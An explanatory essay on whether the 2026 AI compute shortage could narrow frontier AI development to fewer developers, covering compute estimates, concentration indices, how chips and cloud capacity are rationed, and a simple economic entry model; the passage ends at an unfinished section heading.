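# Would a compute shortage leave frontier AI to fewer developers?

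## Frontier developers and the compute they use today

Frontier developers are organisations that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They research, train and run models using compute, the computing capacity supplied by specialised chips in large data centres. During 2026, developers wanted more compute at current prices than suppliers could deliver. This shortage, called compute scarcity, might reduce the number of frontier developers. Smaller laboratories could drop out, and so could developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Only a few well-supplied firms and states would then develop frontier AI.

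Discussions of a compute shortage tend to conflate the claim that it would leave fewer frontier developers with the claim that fewer developers would be safer, because they might race less and find it easier to agree to slow down. Either claim could be true without the other. Assessing either one requires knowing who has the compute now and how their shares would change without a shortage.

### What the chips do

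An accelerator is a chip built for AI workloads, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or an Amazon Trainium. Training and running a model both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and an accelerator does many of these multiplications at once. The usual unit for comparing fleets of different chips is the H100-equivalent, named after Nvidia's H100. In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

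H100-equivalents measure theoretical peak arithmetic speed. They leave out memory, which matters a great deal when a model works through a long task for a user. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, reports another Epoch AI index that takes this kind of work into account. By that index, Nvidia's recent GB300 chip can handle eight times as much of it as the older H200, a far wider gap than their peak speeds suggest, though in a test with one real model the GB300 reached only about half its calculated throughput. Two developers with equal H100-equivalents may therefore have quite different capacity to serve customers.

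Research experiments, training runs and inference (running a finished model for users) all use the same chips. Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that it runs compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and at most 27 percent of that went to serving paying customers. About two-thirds went to training, research and internal use, even though Anthropic reported that customer demand exceeded the compute it had. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025. In a shortage, either company would have to choose between serving current customers and developing its next model.

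### From factory to developer

Many firms handle an accelerator before a developer can use it. Nvidia or AMD designs the chip. A factory, usually in Taiwan, makes the chip, and advanced packaging joins it to stacks of fast memory. Server makers build the result into racks, which a cloud company installs in a data centre and rents out. These cloud companies include hyperscalers, the largest ones, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and neoclouds, newer companies whose main business is renting out accelerators. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reports that under a November 2026 deal the neocloud TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity built on AMD chips over six years.

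Chips take time to go from sale to operation, so the number sold differs from the number running. The neocloud CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and it had cut that to weeks by the end of the year, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 for months after cloud companies had received the hardware.

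Owning compute is also different from using it. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, with Google alone owning about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent nearly all the compute they use. Google DeepMind's parent company, by contrast, owns an enormous amount, but it allocates about half of its machine-learning compute to its cloud business, some of it for outside customers.

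Frontier developers often rent compute from companies that compete with them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power, resell its Claude models and compete with it, and that Amazon and Google are also investors in it. SpaceX, which owns the developer SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), rents a whole data centre to Anthropic. Contracts like these can move compute between competitors without any chips changing owner, and some can be ended at short notice. From early 2027, either side can end the SpaceX deal on 90 days' notice, according to Tom's Hardware. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which relays a report in Fortune, says Anthropic now also plans to lease capacity more directly, with partners providing only the sites, power and operations, so that it depends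 less on suppliers that compete with it.

### How much each developer uses

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of how much compute developers use, rather than how much they own, building on more tentative estimates from May. They cover the five developers Epoch believes had the most compute at the end of 2025. The last two columns below are calculated from the medians.

| Developer | Median, Dec 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of the five | Share squared |
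|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 0.081 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 0.067 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 0.038 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 0.026 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 0.010 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | | 100% | 0.222 |

The figures vary a lot in quality. OpenAI disclosed the electrical power of its data centres, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted that into chips; a separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million, which is reassuringly close. Anthropic's number leans on a memo in which OpenAI put its rival at 1.4 gigawatts. Tangermann, in *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, quotes the same memo boasting that OpenAI's lead was widening, so its source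 was hardly neutral, and Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only about 42 percent of OpenAI's. For DeepMind, Epoch AI started from the 5 million or so H100-equivalents that Google owned, took about 69 percent as up and running, and assigned 46 percent of those to DeepMind. That last percentage could plausibly be anything from a third to two-thirds. OpenAI's place at the top is accordingly insecure, and SpaceXAI's at the bottom only probable. (The documentation gives SpaceXAI 635,000, slightly more than the announcement.)

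The five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter. The medians in the table add up to 38 percent of the running chips. If installation takes two quarters, only about 12 million were running and the five used roughly half, although a longer lag would also lower the estimates for DeepMind and Meta. There are no good data on installation time, so the share could be higher than 38 percent. Epoch AI thinks the rest is likely used by less well-resourced language-model developers, companies running open-weight models, and systems that recommend content, generate images or do biology. Long cloud contracts already commit much of this remaining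 compute, so it is not idle capacity available to rent.

Epoch AI's estimates stop at December 2025, and the ranking for that month may well be out of date. The evidence for 2026 is piecemeal. Epoch AI estimates that by mid-2026 SpaceXAI had around 1.1 million H100-equivalents available, even after its parent had rented about 280,000 to Anthropic. An Amazon campus in Indiana that serves Anthropic grew by around 200,000 H100-equivalents in six months. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 figure.

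### How concentrated the field is

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. One divided by the index is the effective number of developers, meaning the number of equal-sized developers that would be equally concentrated. The squared shares in the table sum to 0.222, which gives an effective number of 4.5. An even split among the five developers would give 5, so their compute is divided almost evenly.

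That result is less uncertain than the estimates behind it. Five equal developers would score 0.20, the lowest possible value for five, so 0.22 is close to the minimum. Moving DeepMind to the top of its interval raises the index only to 0.245, or 4.1 effective developers. Epoch AI's rougher figures for the end of 2024 also give about 0.22. During 2025, the five medians together grew about 4.2-fold while the world's stock roughly tripled, so the leading group's share of the world's compute grew, but compute did not become more concentrated within the group.

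Because the Herfindahl index squares each developer's share, small developers barely affect it. Adding a sixth developer with 50,000 H100-equivalents raises the effective number of developers only from 4.51 to 4.58. A dozen small laboratories could close with little change in the index, and a shortage threatens small laboratories first. The index is good at showing whether the gaps between the leaders are growing, but a plain count is better for tracking exits. Epoch AI's list does not provide that count because it so far leaves out the Chinese laboratories.

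Other measures give very different results. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, computed or collected concentration indices for each stage of the supply chain as of July 2026. He follows American competition authorities in multiplying the index by 10,000 and treating anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

| What the index counts | Index (out of 10,000) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
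| Frontier model releases, by developer, 2025 | about 490 | 20 |
| Model usage on OpenRouter, by provider, July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure, by company | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Compute of Epoch AI's five developers, December 2025 | 2,219 | 4.5 |
| Frontier model releases, by country, 2023 | 2,977 | 3.4 |
| High-bandwidth memory, by company | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Frontier model releases, by country, January–July 2026 | 5,539 | 1.8 |
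| Advanced packaging, by company | 8,100 | 1.2 |

The index is 490 by developer and 5,539 by country because the country figure adds developers' shares together before squaring them. If twenty developers, ten American and ten Chinese, each had a 5 percent share, the index by developer would be 20 times 5 squared, or 500. Grouping the same developers by country would give two shares of 50 percent and an index of 5,000. The lower figure is relevant to competition between companies, and the higher one to dealings between the two governments. The 5,539 is provisional because it comes from only 23 models. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 models and American ones 68, and those two shares alone give an index of about 4,000.

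Releases and compute also differ because a count of releases gives every model the same weight, whether it came from a fleet of a million chips or a small rented cluster. The 164 models in Akimitsu's one-year sample include far more organisations than anyone would place at the frontier. Usage on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many developers' models, leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly, and Akimitsu calls it a snapshot of one platform. The compute index is also biased, because it uses shares of the total for five companies that Epoch AI chose for their size. Dividing the same five medians by the 16 million running worldwide, and adding nothing for everyone else, lowers the index to about 325.

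Many organisations can release a respectable model, but only a handful have a million accelerators. Even fewer companies operate further up the supply chain. Three make the memory, and one, TSMC, does about 90 percent of advanced packaging. A shortage at those stages affects every developer, regardless of the index value for developers.

### The trend before any shortage

The largest users of compute were gaining share already. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, against a rough tripling of the world total in 2025. To show where that leads, Epoch AI imagines two leaders, in effect OpenAI and Anthropic, that start with 20 percent of world compute and quadruple every year while the total triples. Their share grows by a third each year:

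share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

In Epoch AI's illustration, the leading developers' share of compute doubles to 40 percent in about two and a half years and passes 80 percent within five. Epoch AI calls the illustration naive, and the trend cannot continue indefinitely, because once the leaders hold most of the stock, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production allows. Before the present shortage, *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, had already projected that compute use would concentrate in the leading developers by December 2027.

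Everyone else loses share in this illustration, but their combined compute still grows 2.75-fold in the first year. By the fifth year it grows only 1.3-fold, which would feel like a shortage to a small laboratory even though factories were still tripling the total stock on schedule.

The effect of a shortage is whatever it adds to this trend. A developer's share changes with the ratio of its compute growth to the world's, so a slowdown that affects everyone equally does not alter how fast shares change. World compute, in peak 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, by the Epoch AI estimate in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. If the two leaders had kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world total grew at that slower rate, their share would double in 1.6 years instead of two and a half. If their growth had slowed in proportion, to about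 3.5-fold, the doubling would still take two and a half years. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was 3.8 times that of a year earlier, which hints at the faster doubling, but spending is a poor guide to the number of chips when prices are rising.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Epoch AI names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely causes of this year's tight supply. If their demand produced the shortage, their share of compute would rise during it whether or not scarcity held anyone else back. A separate effect of scarcity would show up in how sellers divided the new supply. When the world's stock of compute triples in a year, two-thirds of the units running at the end of the year are new.

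## How scarce chips and cloud capacity are shared out

Suppose all the accelerators running in the world provide 100 units of compute, of which two leading developers use 20 and everyone else uses 80. At the growth rates in Epoch AI's illustration, the total would triple to 300 in a normal year and the leaders' compute would quadruple to 80. The leaders would therefore take 60 of the 200 new units, and everyone else would take 140. Suppose instead that a shortage halves the new supply to 100 units.

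If suppliers halve every buyer's new units, the leaders add 30 and end with 50 of 200, or 25 percent, slightly less than the 26.7 percent they would have had in a normal year. If suppliers fill the leaders' contracts first, the leaders still add 60 and end with 80 of 200, or 40 percent. Everyone else shares the remaining 40 new units, and their combined stock grows to 1.5 times its starting size instead of the 2.75 times it would have reached in a normal year.

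| New supply | Leaders' share if all cuts are equal | Leaders' share if they come first | Growth of everyone else if leaders come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (normal) | 26.7% | 26.7% | 2.75-fold |
| 150 | 26.0% | 32.0% | 2.1-fold |
| 100 | 25.0% | 40.0% | 1.5-fold |
| 60 | 23.8% | 50.0% | none |

If all buyers are cut equally, the leaders' share never rises above 26.7 percent, however deep the shortage. If the leaders are supplied first, their share rises as supply falls, until only 60 new units are available and the leaders get all of them. Any shift in shares therefore depends mainly on how the chips are allocated, and the size of the shortage matters much only when some buyers have priority.

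Rationing means sharing out a scarce supply by price, contract, priority or government order. Cloud companies, chip designers and memory makers do the rationing outside government, and in 2026 they used several methods at once.

### Higher prices

The simplest way to share out scarce chips is to charge more for them. The hourly price of an Nvidia H100 on a one-year contract rose 38 percent, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis reported by the Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026). *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, also uses SemiAnalysis data and puts the rise over the previous year at 60 percent. If that rise started from $1.70, the price reached about $2.70 an hour. The H100 was launched in 2022 and would ordinarily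 get cheaper to rent each year.

Other series give different figures. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data showing that rents since January have risen 35 percent for the H100, 160 percent for the H200 and 120 percent for the newer B200. The data come from Ornn, a company that arranges short-term rentals, by way of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch*, an arm of Andreessen Horowitz led Ornn's seed round, so both firms have an interest in an active rental market. Short rentals and one-year contracts are also different products. Rents rose in all the series, but none of them gives a single "price of compute" for 2026.

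Higher prices favour buyers who earn the most from each hour of computing. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which let it pay more for compute out of growing sales. A young laboratory usually pays out of a fixed sum from investors. One such company, the image-generation startup Krea, had rented hundreds of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, at $2.80 an hour for six months, according to Wallstreetcn's *算力 “阶级森严* (2026), a long summary of an April 2026 report by The Information. When Krea tried to rent more, some salespeople stopped answering its calls and others wanted a three-year commitment before they would negotiate. It eventually paid $3.70 an hour on a one-year contract. At that price, the same budget buys 24 percent fewer hours.

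Small customers may also pay more than large ones for the same chip. On 25 November SemiAnalysis told clients that SpaceX had cut its asking price for small, short-term Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per chip to $10–12, according to ITHome's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力* (2026). TMTPost's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* reports that the new price was about the same as Anthropic and Google already paid for large volumes. If so, small customers were being asked to pay 25–50% more than the largest ones before the cut.

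The cut could also mean that the shortage is easing. SpaceX is looking for new tenants for about 50,000 H200s that Anthropic may give up in 2027, although CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) notes that neither company has confirmed this and that Elon Musk says Anthropic wants more capacity. CafeF also mentions a surplus in some markets, especially in Asia. But Nvidia said in November that demand still exceeded supply, and Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze as falling token costs fail to* describes rents in India 20 to 70 percent higher than a year earlier, with growing companies signing three-year contracts. The relief so far seems to be in short rentals of small clusters, which are what small laboratories most need.

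Suppliers have not rationed scarce capacity by price alone. In April the cloud provider Lightning AI had about 40,000 GPUs online and orders for roughly 400,000, from only about 40 customers, even after raising its prices by more than 25 percent in six months. Prices high enough to balance supply and demand would have left no backlog. The orders surely overstate real need, because buyers who fear a shortage order too much. The Journal found that some companies sign for more capacity than they need, and Exame cites a report by Cast AI, which sells software for cutting cloud bills, that 95 percent of the GPU capacity at thousands of organisations sits idle. Even so, a supplier with several times more orders than chips has to choose between customers on some basis other than price.

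### Long contracts and minimum orders

Earlier in the AI boom, a small company could rent a cluster from Amazon without committing for years. Cloud companies now want multiyear contracts, often with as much as 30 percent paid upfront, according to Hindustan Times. Some also require a startup to find a guarantor who will pay if it cannot. These terms protect the supplier, which has bought expensive hardware that loses value, from the risk that demand will fall.

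Microsoft also reportedly required customers who wanted Blackwell chips to take at least 1,000 of them for at least a year. At Krea's price of $3.70 an hour, 1,000 chips cost about $32 million a year. A three-year contract at that price would cost $97 million, and a 30 percent deposit would be $29 million. Krea had raised $83 million in total. Many useful projects are far smaller. The Journal describes a startup that needed 120 GPUs for a two-month training run in 2025 and could not find a suitable contract. At Krea's price, that run would have cost around $640,000, about a fiftieth of the cost of Microsoft's minimum order.

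Long contracts favour buyers who can predict their demand or absorb the loss if they are wrong. If Anthropic rents more than its customers need, it can move the surplus to research. A startup with a single product has no such use for spare chips. Instinct, a fast-growing maker of an AI assistant, recently raised $1 billion, and its chief executive still worries whether to buy compute now for 100 million users it may never have. Buying too much could bankrupt a company like that, and buying too little would slow its growth and frustrate its users. The largest tenants can sometimes avoid this dilemma, as Anthropic can with the 90-day notice clause in its SpaceX lease.

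Money does not always get a company chips. Rediff's *GPU Shortage Puts India's AI Startups In A Bind* (2026) describes Indian startups that have funding and free cloud credits but still wait three to four months for delivery. Juspay, an established payments company that wants to spend more on GPUs, has been promised chips in three to six months. Arcee, an American developer of open-weight models, had secured capital and capacity from an infrastructure partner, but the deal collapsed when the partner's data centre ran late, and Arcee had to start again. A large developer with contracts at ten sites can withstand a delay at one of them.

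Developers that rent chips can also lose them when their leases end, which the example of 100 units leaves out. Many AI startups signed two- or three-year cloud contracts that have now come up for renewal, Wallstreetcn reports, and cloud companies are raising prices or giving the chips to buyers who will pay more. Suppose the leaders are first in line for the halved supply and also get 10 of the 80 units that everyone else was using. They would then have 90 of 200 units, or 45 percent, and everyone else's compute would grow less than 1.4-fold. Developers that own their chips, or that signed long leases before prices rose, do not face this risk until much later.

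Investors have responded by combining the orders of many small companies. The startup accelerator Y Combinator opened a shared cluster for its companies in July 2026, and other venture firms reserve capacity and sublet it, or guarantee their startups' contracts. General Catalyst was considering a similar arrangement in April, and Andreessen Horowitz and Index Ventures made such arrangements during the 2023 shortage. Pooling lets startups meet minimum order sizes, while a guarantee helps those that need a guarantor. Neither increases the supply of chips, so a startup without a well-connected investor may have to wait longer for capacity.

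Other startups are buying hardware outright. Collide, which makes AI agents for the oil and gas industry, considered spending about $500,000 on its own GPUs and renting only the rack space. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* describes the same move among companies that run models for others and previously rented all their hardware. Buying is practical for dozens or hundreds of chips, but a frontier developer uses a million. Exchanges also plan to offer futures on GPU rents, which would protect buyers against price rises, though Newcomer reports that regulators have yet to approve them. Because futures tied to a rental index would pay out money, they would not supply chips to a laboratory whose supplier has run out.

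### Priority for large customers

Microsoft formally ranks customers of its cloud service, Azure, according to a Microsoft insider in The Information's report. The roughly 1,000 customers who spend the most are in the top tier and get chips first. Customers in the next tier spend less but still have their own sales representatives. Distributors such as CDW serve the smaller companies in the bottom tier. Customers waited weeks or months even for older Nvidia chips, and Azure told its staff to expect long waits until at least the end of 2026.

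Azure also applied a "use it or lose it" rule to customers paying by the hour and to startups on free credits. Microsoft tracked how busy their servers were and could withdraw access after only a few idle hours. The rule makes sense when chips are scarce, because it frees idle servers for others, but it favours customers with constant traffic. A company serving users around the clock can easily keep its chips busy, while a small research group often stops between experiments to study the results.

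The evidence for Microsoft's tiers and minimum order is thinner than the number of articles suggests. Exame and Wallstreetcn both relay a report by The Information, which relied on unnamed sources, so neither independently confirms it. MT Newswires' *Market Chatter* (2026) notes that Microsoft and Nvidia did not immediately reply to requests for comment on 24 April, the day the report came out. Other suppliers may have different rules, but founders dealing with a range of cloud companies described similar terms in the Journal six months later.

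Azure's ranking gives priority to a thousand large customers, not just the two leading developers. Few of these customers can be training frontier models, and most belong to "everyone else" in the example. The ranking would therefore move compute from small companies to large ones of all kinds, and the leaders' share might rise only a little. The leaders were also short of chips. The Journal reports that Anthropic had frequent outages in the spring because demand for its coding tool had outgrown its compute. If suppliers had filled the leaders' orders in full, Anthropic probably wouldn't have needed to ask its competitors for help.

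### Suppliers' own AI teams

Cloud companies that develop AI also need chips for their own researchers. The Information reported that Microsoft and other providers were diverting GPUs to internal teams, leaving startups to compete for what remained. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft inks $33 billion in deals with 'neoclouds' like Nebius, CoreWeave* reports that Microsoft also arranged to rent more than 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips from the neocloud Nebius for its own teams, so that it could rent its own data centres to customers. That helps Azure's customers, but leaves Nebius with fewer chips for anyone else, including the startups that Azure turns away.

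A supplier may also refuse a competitor. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, seeking capacity. Meta debated whether to give Anthropic chips and decided not to for now, according to the Journal's unnamed sources, who did not explain the decision. Meta had a motive to refuse because it was trying to catch up with Anthropic. It may also have had little to spare, since it had signed large contracts to rent compute from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Refusal by one rival is a nuisance for Anthropic, which has several other suppliers, but could be much more serious for a laboratory with only one supplier.

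Working for a company that owns its compute does not guarantee a researcher enough of it. Researchers at Google, the largest owner, argue fiercely over who gets it. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a prominent AI researcher. Less than two years later, he wrote to one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and he left for OpenAI shortly afterwards. The co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal allocation process and moves compute to projects he considers important, according to people familiar with the matter. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until he became its chairman in August, has complained that long-term research gets too little compute.

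These disputes are partly about how to value different uses of compute. Cloud customers and Gemini users bring in revenue now, so long-term research is an obvious thing to cut when supply is tight. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar choice when it scaled back its video generator, Sora, to free compute for its main services. Scarcity can thus reduce the variety of frontier research even when no developer drops out, and this change would not show up in a count of developers or an index of their compute.

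### How Nvidia and the memory makers allocate

Nvidia decides which cloud companies get its chips before those companies choose among their own customers. In April 2026 Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Nvidia did not sell to the highest bidder. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CEO Jensen Huang Says NVIDIA ‘Never’ Sells Chips to the Highest Bidder* (2026) quotes him as saying that raising prices when demand is high has "never been a practice of ours". According to SemiWiki's summary of the procedure he described, Nvidia first looks at customers' forecasts and purchase orders, then at whether their data centres are ready, and then fills orders by date. A customer without a finished data centre may lose priority.

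Huang had good reason to present the system as fair, and Nvidia does not publish its order book. He also resigned in November, so his description may not bind his successors. Nvidia's accounts support part of his description. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that the company is absorbing higher component costs to honour prices it had already agreed, and so expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8 percent to 71 or 72 percent. But honouring agreed prices is a weaker commitment than never raising prices in a shortage, and Nvidia plans new prices for its next financial year, which begins in early 2027.

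A queue of this kind favors large buyers, because they can forecast their needs years ahead, order early and have powered buildings waiting. Most small laboratories don't join the queue, because they rent from a company that does. They may not benefit from Nvidia's restraint on price either. If a cloud company buys chips at an agreed price while rents are rising by 60 percent, it can keep much of the difference. Wallstreetcn reports that the shortage has improved cloud companies' margins.

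Memory makers also use long contracts. Rediff reports that the main producers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, have already committed their 2026 supply. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters, and it attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory deals. Some of the commitments run beyond 2029. Nvidia may also prepay suppliers to help them expand, which would create some capacity that would not otherwise exist. But smaller chip designers, which might have offered small laboratories an alternative to Nvidia, have to compete for the remaining memory.

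Nvidia nevertheless has a reason to help its smaller customers stay in business. If a handful of hyperscalers bought nearly all its chips, each could bargain hard over price, and Google and Amazon already make chips of their own. Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* introduces an interview in which Patel argues that Huang was funding neoclouds to bring about a "multipolar world".

Nvidia's sales fit that argument quite well. In the quarter to October 2026, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products, up 71 percent from a year earlier. Other buyers, including neoclouds and ordinary companies, bought $47.5 billion, up 195 percent. These figures imply that the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell from about 69 percent to 56 percent in a year of shortage. If Nvidia had served its biggest customers first, their share should have risen. Part of the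 fall may be due to hyperscalers using more of their own chips and so needing fewer of Nvidia's.

But few of the buyers whose share grew are small laboratories. Microsoft's internal teams may use a chip that Nvidia sells to Nebius, and Anthropic or Meta may use one that it sells to CoreWeave. Nvidia can therefore spread its chips among more cloud companies while the same few developers use them. Its financial support follows a similar pattern. It has $32 billion in agreements with neoclouds that give it a share of their rental income above a guaranteed minimum. It has also given guarantees that expose it to up to $118 billion, of which $105 billion supports a single campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases.

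Nvidia's interest in having many customers mainly protects competition between cloud companies. A small laboratory benefits only if some of those companies want small customers. A neocloud that has borrowed heavily to buy its chips has the same reasons as Microsoft to prefer a customer who will rent thousands of them for several years.

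## When higher compute costs drive developers out

A developer drops out when it no longer expects its sales or investors to cover the cost of continuing. It can survive a late delivery of chips, as Arcee did when its partner's data centre fell behind. Much of the cost of continuing is fixed, because a developer has to train a model before it can sell access to it, and training costs the same whether the model ends up with a thousand users or a hundred million. Higher compute prices raise this fixed cost, which limits how many developers the market can support.

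### How a fixed cost limits the number of firms

Suppose *n* identical firms sell the same product. Each pays a fixed cost *F* (here, training a model) and a further cost *c* for every unit it sells (the compute needed to run the model). The price falls as the firms' total output *Q* rises:

price = *a* − *bQ*

The demand intercept *a* is the price at which nobody buys, and the slope *b* is the fall in price for each extra unit sold. Each firm chooses its own output *q*, taking its rivals' output as given. One more unit earns the firm a margin of *a* − *bQ* − *c*, but it also lowers the price of the units the firm already sells, which costs it *bq*. The firm expands until the gain and the loss are equal. Since *Q* = *nq*, each firm sells

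*q* = (*a* − *c*) / (*b*(*n* + 1))

The margin at that output is *bq*, so each firm earns *bq*² before paying its fixed cost. If *M* stands for (*a* − *c*)/√*b*, which is higher in a larger or more profitable market, then

profit before fixed cost = *M*² / (*n* + 1)²

A firm stays only if this profit is at least *F*. Taking square roots and rearranging gives the largest number of firms that can survive:

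*n* ≤ *M*/√*F* − 1

| *M* | *F* | Firms that survive | Profit of each before fixed cost | Profit of each if one more entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 5 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| 12 | 9 | 3 | 9.0 | 5.8 |
| 9 | 9 | 2 | 9.0 | 5.1 |

Higher compute prices make training more expensive, which raises *F* and reduces the number of firms from five to three. They also make each answer more expensive to produce, which raises *c*, lowers *M*, and drives out one more firm.

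Growing demand, by contrast, lets the market support more developers. If the number of customers rises 2.25-fold and each has the same demand as before, *b* falls and *M* rises from 12 to 18. Five firms can then survive even when *F* is 9. This matters in 2026 because growing demand helped cause the shortage. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation*, Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year was 14 times that of a year earlier, while its compute bill was 3.8 times as large. If the whole market had grown like that, it could support more developers than before, but some of Anthropic's growth probably came from taking business from rivals.

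The model also assumes that firms can buy as much compute as they want at a given price, which they cannot do in a shortage. In the first row, where *b* equals 1, five firms each sell 2 units at a margin of 2 and earn 4. If there are only enough chips for each to sell 1.5 units, total sales fall from 10 to 7.5, and customers bid the price up by 2.5. Firms that still rent their chips at the old price then have a margin of 4.5 and earn 6.75 each, more than before the shortage. But if cloud companies raise rents until the firms want no more than 1.5 units each, the margin shrinks to 1.5 and each firm earns only 2.25. That does not cover a fixed cost of 4, and two of the five have to leave. A shortage can therefore raise profits for developers with old leases and drive out some whose leases are up for renewal.

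Outside funding is a larger omission. The model removes any firm that loses money, yet Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026. The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk clarifies SpaceX’s Colossus AI lease with Anthropic* (2026) reports that xAI lost more than $6 billion in 2025. Investors cover losses like these because they hope for large profits later, and Google and Meta can cover theirs from advertising. A developer without such backing may not leave at once, because it can keep selling access to a model it has already trained as long as the income exceeds the running costs. It has to decide whether to quit when it needs to pay for its next model.

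### A crowded tier below a concentrated frontier

Before the present shortage, the economists Vipra and Korinek (2023) applied this reasoning to AI in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*. They expected a few firms to dominate the most advanced models and many to compete behind them. If several firms train models to do the same work, each pays the fixed cost, so production would be cheapest with a single firm, but that firm would have great power over prices. Developers behind the frontier can train smaller models on older chips and hire from a larger pool of engineers.

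The frontier soon became more crowded than this account suggested. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) counted 16 laboratories whose models had overtaken the original GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on a ranking based on users' votes. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra took its rise as evidence that the market was open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts", which is a demanding condition. The original GPT-4 was also 20 months old by then, and the leaders had since released better models, so many of the 16 had overtaken GPT-4 without catching up with the leaders.

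The fierce competition of 2024 did not mean that all these laboratories could last. Korinek and Vipra cite observers who thought the leaders' prices barely covered the cost of running their models, and compare this to Bertrand competition, in which firms with identical products undercut one another until the price equals the unit cost. Firms in the entry model above keep some margin, but under Bertrand competition two firms are enough to eliminate it, and neither recovers its training costs. A large number of developers can survive such a price war only if investors cover their losses or their models differ enough for customers to pay extra.

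Higher compute costs do not seem to have driven out Anthropic, at least. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* gives the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.3 billion. That is nearly seven times what it spent on serving its paying customers. Serving them took up at most 27 percent of its compute bill, and most of the rest went on fixed costs that a smaller rival would have to match from much lower sales.

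The shortage also weakens the argument that developers could still compete below the frontier. Vipra and Korinek expected competition there partly because older chips would be cheap and plentiful. But in 2026 the four-year-old H100 became more expensive to rent, so developers who had given up on the frontier also faced higher costs.

### What a frontier-scale site costs

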